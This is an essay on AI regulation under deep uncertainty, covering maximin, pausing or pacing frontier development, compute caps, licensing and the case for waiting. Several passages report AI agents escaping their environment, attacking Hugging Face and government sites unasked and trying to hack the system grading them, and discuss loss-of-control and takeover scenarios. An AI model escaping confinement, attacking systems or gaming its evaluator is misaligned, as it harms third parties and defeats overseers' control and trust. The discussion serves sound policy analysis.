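# Regulating AI under deep uncertainty: the case for rules built for intermediate risk

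## Why uncertainty about AI makes rules hard to write

AI regulation is the set of statutes, agency rules and court doctrines that governments use to try to limit the harms of artificial intelligence without losing its benefits. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that lawmakers in US states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Some concern faked images, others biased hiring software or AI systems that escape human control. The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since August 2024. Rules are hardest to write for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because nobody can reliably predict what the next ones will do or what the consequences will be.

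### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists use the word risk for situations in which the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. A gambler at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets does not know where the ball will land, but knows that each number has one chance in 37. The price of copper in twenty years is different, because no calculation gives a sound probability that it will be higher, lower or about the same. Both examples come from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of cases like the copper price, "We simply do not know". Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, so many economists call this second kind of situation Knightian uncertainty. Policy analysts often call it deep uncertainty, and include cases in which experts offer probabilities but cannot agree on them.

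A regulator can sometimes justify a rule without knowing how large its benefits will be. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, with no way to tell where in that range. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method, breakeven analysis, works only when the whole range of possible outcomes supports the same decision. It can't settle the question when a technology might do no damage, do $900 billion of damage, or end the human race, and its benefits are just as uncertain. Sunstein notes that some people appear to put AI in that class.

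Some AI risks are not deeply uncertain. Criminals are known to use AI for fraud, and researchers can study how. Disagreement is deepest about the gravest outcomes. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn of severe and potentially irreversible harms, but add that experts disagree on how probable they are.

### Four unknowns

"Uncertainty about AI" covers at least four separate questions, and an answer to one leaves the rest open.

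Developers can forecast a model's average error in training rather well, because it falls along a smooth curve as they add data, computing power and model size. But the curve gives little indication of which practical abilities will appear, as Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain difficult for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25%.

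The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths for AI abilities to 2030: progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A law that takes three years to draft and phase in would apply to a very different technology on each path.

Even if the first two questions had answers, it would still be uncertain how much harm follows from a given ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers and defenders can both use that skill, and it remains unclear which will gain more from it. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Yet it is hard to judge how much the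 difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still protects the public.

Lawmakers tend to pass over the question of whether a given rule would reduce the harm, which is no easier to answer than the others. A ban on biased decision software may hand the decisions back to people, who have biases of their own. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. The choice of rule also depends on how much capable AI costs to build. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, contrasts the $100 million or more that a modern model cost to build from scratch with Vicuna, which a small team derived from a public model for $300 and claimed was not far behind the best of its day. A rule for a handful of large firms may be enough if capable AI stays expensive,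 but it will miss most of the people it needs to cover if capable AI becomes cheap.

### The timing dilemma

Delaying regulation is attractive because some deep uncertainty becomes ordinary risk as data accumulate. But the technology keeps changing during the delay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

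The second half of the dilemma is about people more than machines. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the loss of control to the users and institutions that arrange their habits around a technology, and to the groups that form with an interest in keeping it as it is. With AI this happens quickly. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by the time Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. The loss of control is literal when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Kolt and colleagues compare the position to a pandemic, in which closing a border does most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

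Rules, like technologies, become harder to change over time, so regulating early carries its own risk. Firms build compliance departments around a law, agencies hire staff for it, and later legislators amend it instead of starting again. A government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

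*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not think it hopeless. He advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct later. Among other things, he recommended keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on any one. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with his remedies.

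### The pacing problem

New technologies also usually advance faster than governments can make rules for them. Scholars call this lag the pacing problem, a term that Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, explained to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018).

The pacing problem differs from Collingridge's dilemma, although *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) rightly treats one as making the other worse. Collingridge's dilemma comes from missing knowledge, so even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would face it. The pacing problem would remain even if legislators foresaw everything correctly, because drafting, negotiation, court review and hiring all take time.

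The AI Act is an example of both. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, its drafters first wrote rules for AI systems based on their use. Then general-purpose models, which have thousands of uses, became central to the industry, and the drafters added provisions for them late in the process. One of these relied on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Developers then began to get large gains from calculation done after training, while the model works on a user's question, and officials had to adjust again through a code of practice. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are also slow enough for the delay itself to shape outcomes.

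One expert in a survey of specialists on European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), called the claim that regulation lags behind technology "an old argument and not universally true". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and rejects the premise that the law is what must withstand the future. The objection is strong for general laws, since a prohibition on fraud still applies when fraudsters change their tools. It is much weaker for rules written in technical terms, such as an amount of training compute, as many frontier AI proposals are.

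"Pacing the frontier", unlike the pacing problem of slow law, is a proposal to deliberately control how fast developers build the most capable AI, without necessarily stopping them. The phrase became current in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement under that name, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for such control, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses the phrase to mean control over when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability.

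### Mild, middle and extreme scenarios

Writers on AI policy can't agree on the odds of different futures, so they reason from scenarios, often without spelling them out. Three scenarios are enough to describe most of the disagreements. They differ in how much harm AI does and whether society can recover from it.

In a mild scenario, existing law and institutions can handle AI's harms. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a thousand convincing scam letters causes real losses, but police, banks and courts already deal with fraud. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many foreseeable misuses of AI, including identity fraud, are already illegal.

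In a middle scenario, AI becomes much more capable and its failures become larger and more frequent, causing serious harm from which society can still recover. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls wastewater treatment, malfunctions and releases untreated effluent, damaging human health and marine life. Engineers can shut down and repair the plant, but only after people have fallen ill. A smaller event of this type has already happened. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

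In an extreme scenario, AI causes irreversible catastrophe, up to human extinction. The usual example is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. In September, Axios quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, on agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Ball considered loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

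"Middle" refers to severity, not likelihood. It is also not an average of the other two, since an average would require the missing probabilities. The borders between the three are blurry. The Hugging Face incident, for example, can be read as proof that companies catch and correct such failures, or as an early sign of failures they will not catch.

### What a rule attaches to, and when it takes effect

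A legislator who has settled on a scenario still has to decide what the rule should regulate. The main candidates are the model, the company that develops it, the way someone uses it, and the outcome.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which drew much of its ability from "thinking" longer before it answered, and a small version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They prefer to place duties on companies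 rather than models, for instance on companies whose annual spending on AI research passes a set amount, because a large developer remains identifiable when its methods change. Their proposal assumes that danger comes from large spenders, which cheap systems like Vicuna could make untrue.

Rules about use apply to AI in a particular setting. Colorado's AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. Such a rule can fit its setting closely, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the burden on users can exceed that of regulating models. A rule about outcomes, such as liability for injury, requires the least technical foresight because whoever is responsible pays, regardless of how the system works internally. Rules about models or companies usually need a threshold, a measured level above which the duties apply, and Bommasani and colleagues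 regard thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

A separate choice is whether a rule applies before or after harm occurs. Some rules apply before, such as licences, compulsory testing before release and limits on what a model may be able to do. Others apply afterwards, such as duties to report incidents or to remove faked intimate images when a victim gives notice. Liability compensates people after they are injured, but the prospect of paying also makes companies careful in advance.

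Curl and Rozenshtein compare the drawbacks of preventing harm with those of responding to it afterwards. Prevention is most valuable when harm is fast or irreversible. Damages can compensate someone for an injury, for example, but they can't undo a fake video's effect on voters. Prevention also requires predicting the harm, and with a general-purpose technology, rules based on such predictions can easily restrict harmless uses. Rules that respond to harm let society learn from actual cases, but the victims may wait years for compensation or lack the money to sue. The burden of prevention falls first on developers and their customers, while the burden of waiting for harm falls first on victims. In an extreme scenario, responding afterwards fails altogether because there may be no working court left to hear claims.

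### Four positions

There are four competing approaches to regulating AI under this uncertainty. The first is to plan for the worst case by choosing the rules whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a principle known as maximin. The second is to wait for evidence and hold regulatory power in reserve. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* makes this case in financial terms, arguing that the ability to decide later has a value of its own. The third is to build rules for the middle scenario, with duties strong enough for serious but recoverable harm but weaker than an expected catastrophe would require. The fourth is to prepare and adapt without choosing a scenario, by investing now in the information, staff and legal powers that would let a government respond to whatever happens.

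## Planning for the worst case

A regulator who follows maximin compares rules only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are. If u(a, s) is the value of rule a in scenario s, the regulator chooses the rule whose lowest u(a, s) across all scenarios is highest.

Sunstein explains the appeal of maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome is a slap rather than a bullet. Someone who knew that option A almost always paid out might sensibly choose it, but someone with no idea of the odds would look reckless to take it.

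### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher John Rawls, who made the maximin rule famous, considered it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He thought it most plausible when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, when the person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options might lead to outcomes that person could hardly accept.

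Gardiner used these conditions to repair the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a potentially dangerous technology before anyone has proved it harmful. His narrower version applies only when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein says the crops example now looks badly out of date, as does the social theorist Jon Elster's use of similar reasoning against nuclear power. Both cases are a warning for AI, because careful people used this kind of reasoning and probably misjudged the technology.

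Extinction from AI fits two of the conditions well, since the odds are disputed and the outcome is unacceptable. It fits the condition about gains less well. Sunstein considers that condition too strict for real policy, because avoiding a catastrophe nearly always means giving something up. He would have officials ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society loses by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. For example, if a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, strict maximin requires a ban, which is hard to defend if society can easily absorb the loss. If the worst case is extinction, the loss is incomparably greater, and the argument depends on how much society must give up to prevent it.

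Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, though he does not claim that rationality requires maximin. He accepts that governments may end up taking too many precautions.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He was answering critics who thought governments should not act on extinction risks that nobody can quantify. He points out that governments already regulate pandemics and genetic modification without exact odds. He also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk from AI by splitting it into steps and looking for precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which bears on whether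 it will surpass them generally. One system that was meant to quickly sort data deleted it instead, which bears on whether developers can control what an AI system aims at. Humans have driven many less capable species to extinction, which bears on what a more capable AI might do to humans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety research takes time, and that there may be realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only if developers slow down to let that research catch up. He writes that anyone who accepts that such scenarios exist but rules out slowing down has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" if one of them comes true.

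### Why law neglects extreme harms

Legislators do not usually plan for the worst case unless forced to. The legal scholar Kolt examined this problem in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). Nassim Taleb, a writer on financial risk, popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt's AI examples include a system for optimising agriculture that causes large-scale crop failures, and a drug discovery tool that someone uses to design chemical weapons.

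Kolt offers several reasons for the neglect. People, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare events even when the consequences would be enormous. Standard risk analysis makes this worse by encouraging officials to dismiss risks that seem improbable or that they cannot quantify. The market does not correct the neglect, because a company that neglects safety keeps the profit while most of the harm falls on other people. When Kolt wrote, only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety.

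He found that the American and European proposals of the time did too little about general-purpose systems, the spread of AI to malicious users, and damage to social and political institutions. The EU has since narrowed the first gap by adding provisions for general-purpose models to its AI Act.

Kolt wants officials to keep weighing costs against benefits but to give the worst outcomes more weight than usual. He criticises the precautionary principle for ignoring what society loses by not using a technology, and warns that heavy restrictions could slow research that makes AI safer. His approach is more moderate than strict maximin and much easier to apply to an ordinary bill.

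### A halt or a licence

As of 2026, people who plan for the worst case disagree about what it requires. Some want developers to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, slowing to 50 km/h does not remove the danger, so the driver has to stop.

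The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has described how the US government could impose a temporary halt with little preparation. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, so they would keep earning money but could not train new models. When the group published this idea in the summer of 2026, its staff disagreed about whether to begin aggressive restrictions immediately. By 1 December, one of them was recommending a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The US would use the pause to show China that it was serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

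A licensing system lets development continue but makes the developer prove that its next step is safe. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that the developer has met clear safety standards. The developer's evidence should be at least as detailed as what regulators now expect for nuclear power or commercial flight. This would be far more than AI companies have to do now.

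It is much harder to say what level of risk a licence should allow. The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors with access to a company's internal systems could estimate the existential risk it creates, and that the government could set a maximum. Its worked example assumes a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. With the limit in place, the chance falls to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China, or roughly 1% per company per month when spread over three companies. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project's figures are only illustrative, but they show how far a workable licence might be from the safety people expect of one. A strict maximin regulator could not issue such a licence, since the worst outcome would remain possible.

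### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had not supported the idea in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so developers would have had little use for the extra time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take control of much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He estimated that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

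The AI Futures Project would slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies spend on it. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), each company logs every job its chips run, classifies the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. The company then shifts computing power away from making models more capable. In the paper's illustration, the share for capabilities research drops from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean's main estimate is that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the phase in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They say a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to put a more durable system in place.

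The plan depends on being able to tell which work makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so a cap could limit some of the safety research that the delay is supposed to make time for. A narrower definition would let companies relabel capabilities research as safety work.

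*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for a federal law covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei argues that a speed limit banning all AI help would make little sense, because developers already use AI for mundane tasks such as filtering data. But he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their own successors without human understanding. His proposed dividing line, which Lifland quotes in full, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

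Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. He argues that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), discusses both arguments.

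Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The article links the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström, who had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h, now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

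| Measure | Estimated delay | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points | Lifland |
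| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project and are highly uncertain, so they are better for ranking the measures than for predicting dates. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule applies to every incremental model improvement. On these figures, the speed limit would add much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Most of that time would have to come from his other measures.

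Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and he agrees with Amodei about risk assessments, testing and evaluators. They differ on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland expects that it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He also prefers limits on computing power to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful management will be enough. That is fair, but Lifland's estimate of many years is also a judgement, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system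 safe.

### The cost of avoiding every catastrophe

Critics object that maximin ignores probability and so can forbid almost anything. Sunstein imagines a society that faces perhaps 1,000 hazards, each of which might be catastrophic and has unknown odds. It also faces as many hazards that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Removing any one hazard is expensive, so if the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left for the disasters that are very likely.

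The usual reply is that the rule should apply only to credible threats, and only when they can be avoided without giving up too much. But Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay.

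Supporters of a slowdown can answer that it only delays these gains. This argument works well for a pause of a year or two but poorly for a permanent ban. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, believes that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

Some economists make the related criticism that maximin is rational only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this criticism in cases of true deep uncertainty because it assumes that people have probabilities to weigh. He concedes that it has some force when people know that the probability lies within a low range.

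### Catastrophes that restraint could cause

Strict rules can have terrible worst cases too. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A government or coalition strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might also be strong enough to dominate everyone else, particularly if it did the remaining AI research itself. Restraint could also let authoritarian states catch up with democracies. Chips and research ideas could accumulate during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. Delaying advanced AI would also prolong exposure to other dangers it might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

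If acting and not acting could both end in extinction or permanent tyranny, their worst outcomes may be equally bad, in which case strict maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Supporters of restraint reply that the danger of concentrating power depends on the form restraint takes. Carlsmith points out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and that there is still more than one manufacturer. A domestic AI regulator could work the same way and concentrate much less power than a single international project would. Expiry dates and oversight by several independent bodies would reduce the risk further.

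Racing ahead also carries risks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rival states may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. Patell and Guest suggest that the US could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

The risk of waiting longer can be roughly estimated. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over the next hundred years. At that rate, a year's delay adds about 0.06 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if a year of safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that. Delay is riskier for people who mainly want to live to see AI's benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that they have on average a 2.5% chance of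 dying in each year of waiting, although Carlsmith thinks this is too high. These calculations favour a short delay if safety research is productive. They also rely on probabilities, so anyone who uses them has moved from maximin to ordinary weighing of risks.

### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. However unlikely the victim finds the threat, the stranger can name a harm so large that handing over the wallet seems the better bet. *Rules for Robots*, Broughel's paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tells AI regulators to avoid the same trap. Strict maximin is especially vulnerable because it gives a one-in-a-trillion disaster as much weight as a likely one.

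Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic excludes the mugger. Supporters of precaution add that the odds for AI are not tiny. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He accepts that these are best guesses, but the argument does not need an exact figure. Sunstein describes cases of "bounded uncertainty", in which people know only a range for the chance of catastrophe, such as 1% to 5%. Even at 1%, the expected loss from human extinction is about 80 million lives.

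Sceptics can reply that nobody has established the bottom of the range for AI. Tokson's method multiplies the chances of each step, so the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the chances of building superhuman AI, of losing control of its aims, and of extinction as a result are 50%, 20% and 50%, the overall risk is 5%. If they are 10%, 5% and 10%, it is 0.05%, a hundred times lower.

Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Broughel accepts that existential risks deserve careful evaluation, but would give them priority only when someone has shown that the danger is large enough. Tokson would let regulators act on experts' warnings. Events since Tokson wrote in 2024 have strengthened his side. In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Regulators no longer need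 analogies to know that capable AI can pursue the wrong aims, though the incident does not establish that such agents could cause extinction.

### Development abroad

If one country restricts AI, companies elsewhere may continue. Broughel fears that hasty rules will put the US at a disadvantage in the race to develop advanced AI. Amodei gives the same concern as a reason for rejecting a pause, since he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. This is a serious objection for a worst-case planner, because a halt that lets a less careful developer take the lead could make the worst outcome more likely.

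The AI Futures Project replies that the US has some time to spare. It put the American lead at about four to eight months in the summer of 2026, but estimated that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods and would have less to copy. Going faster might not preserve the lead, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state. If China seemed about to overtake the US, the US could speed up again.

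China might also choose to slow down. Carlsmith shows that the two countries need not be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though many people assume they are. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have good reason to race. If the rival holds back, racing raises the danger from 10% to 50%. If extinction counts as worth nothing, holding back is then better as long as you value a world shared with your rival at more than five ninths of one your country leads. Each side wants to wait if it expects the other to wait, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. The argument fails if either government does not believe in the danger.

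An agreement would also have to survive attempts to cheat. Inspectors can find large data centres, but improvements in methods are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could match the paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow these improvements too. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

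Approving new development under such an agreement may be harder than stopping it. International inspectors would need to see a company's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next model was safe, and each government would suspect that some inspectors were working for the other side.

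## Waiting for evidence before regulating

A halt or a licensing system requires officials to define safe AI before they have much experience of unsafe AI. Supporters of delay expect officials to define it badly and to leave behind laws that outlast the technology they address. They accept that AI will do some harm in the meantime, but they think that courts, existing statutes and later legislation can deal with most of it, whereas a mistaken law is very hard to remove.

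### The option to regulate later

Will Rinehart made the financial version of this argument in his essay for AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington. A company with the right to drill an oil field can wait and drill only if the oil price rises. Economists call such a right a real option, and it has value even while unused. Rinehart argues that regulators hold something similar because they can act now or decide later, so they should count the flexibility they would lose against a new rule.

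Suppose, for example, that a law would save society $10 billion if a type of AI turns out to be dangerous and cost $8 billion if it turns out to be harmless, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Passing the law now is worth $1 billion on average. If legislators wait a year and find out which is true, they will pass it only if the AI is dangerous. Even if the delay costs $2 billion in that case, waiting is worth $4 billion on average. Greater uncertainty makes waiting look better. With a possible gain of $20 billion and a possible loss of $18 billion, acting now is still worth $1 billion, but waiting is worth $9 billion.

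The result depends on the law being hard to reverse. If legislators could repeal it after a year at a loss of only $1 billion, passing it now would be worth $4.5 billion in the first example, slightly more than waiting. Rinehart does not explain why repeal should be difficult, but *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) calls statutes "sticky" because the people who run the compliance systems lobby to keep them. A law in a large market such as California or the EU can also become the standard elsewhere, so one legislature's mistake can spread.

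Existing law would still apply to AI while lawmakers waited for evidence. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection law and powers to recall products. Dickinson and Frazier add the common law, which judges develop case by case. A court can decide whether a company negligently published a falsehood about someone, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it. Dickinson and Frazier admit that courts can be slow, but consider that better than making a mistake permanent.

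The argument for waiting is sound but limited. Nobody can calculate the value of waiting under deep uncertainty, because the calculation depends on unknown probabilities. The argument also assumes that legislators will learn something from a year of waiting.

### Redress instead of prevention

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) starts from the difference between risk and uncertainty. American and European policy has relied on risk management, in which a company identifies what could go wrong and adds controls. Howell thinks this probably works for older AI, which follows rules that programmers wrote. Generative models can produce an endless variety of outputs, and the people and institutions that use them change in response. Nobody can list all the outcomes beforehand, so controls based on a list of expected harms can't prevent the ones missing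 from it.

Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would have governments write rules for particular uses of AI. For example, a hospital using a model to sort patients would follow medical rules, while a bank using the same model to judge loan applications would follow lending rules. She would also have governments concentrate on compensating people after harm occurs, possibly through insurance.

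She is right about unforeseen harms, but developers can already test for some of the gravest foreseen ones, such as help with making biological weapons. Insurance faces the same problem, because an insurer needs some idea of the likely losses to set a premium. If it caps its payments because of that uncertainty, victims bear any losses above the cap.

Rules about how AI is used do have a practical advantage. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate AI use within its borders. He thinks regulating the development of frontier models worldwide would be much harder, partly because governments would struggle to verify that developers were complying.

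But the incidents of summer 2026 happened during development. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the US had not been released. A rule for hospitals or banks would not have applied to those experiments, but the duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for large developers could have. Howell's approach would still let the victims seek compensation if they knew whose agents had attacked them.

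### Ball on premature rules

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 and later joined OpenAI. In a September 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He still favored waiting to regulate because he worried that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement that nobody intended.

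Ball's main example was open models, which anyone can download and run. If a few AI companies become enormously powerful, open models might be an important check on them, and a law that made such models impractical could remove that check before people knew they needed it. Ball allowed that open models might instead turn out to be terrible, but he thought it was too early to tell.

Ball made a similar point about how future models will learn on the job. They might keep a very long record of what they have read and done, and need much the same rules as today's models. Or they might continually rewrite their own weights, which would create quite different risks. Ball did not want a law that assumed either. He would bet his own money on his forecasts, but he thought being 60% or 70% confident was not enough to impose a policy on millions of people.

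Ball did make exceptions. Wiblin, who interviewed him, lists transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, biosecurity and cybersecurity among the measures Ball supported, because they would be useful in almost any future. Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because its liability provisions seemed premature. Then OpenAI released o1, which convinced him that AI would soon become much more capable, and in 2025 he supported a milder successor, SB 53.

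By June 2026 Ball's position had moved further. In *What Should Be Done* (Ball, 2026), he called the catastrophic risks of frontier AI a serious concern and criticised officials who had dismissed them, but he thought the government was now responding badly. It had announced a voluntary testing programme that, in his view, worked as a compulsory licence with no published requirements. Officials had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 was available only to a small group of American companies.

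Ball proposed that government-certified private auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans and how they manage recursive self-improvement. He conceded that a company's own plan is a weak standard, but thought nobody yet knew enough to write a much better one. He had already accepted his job at OpenAI when he made the proposal.

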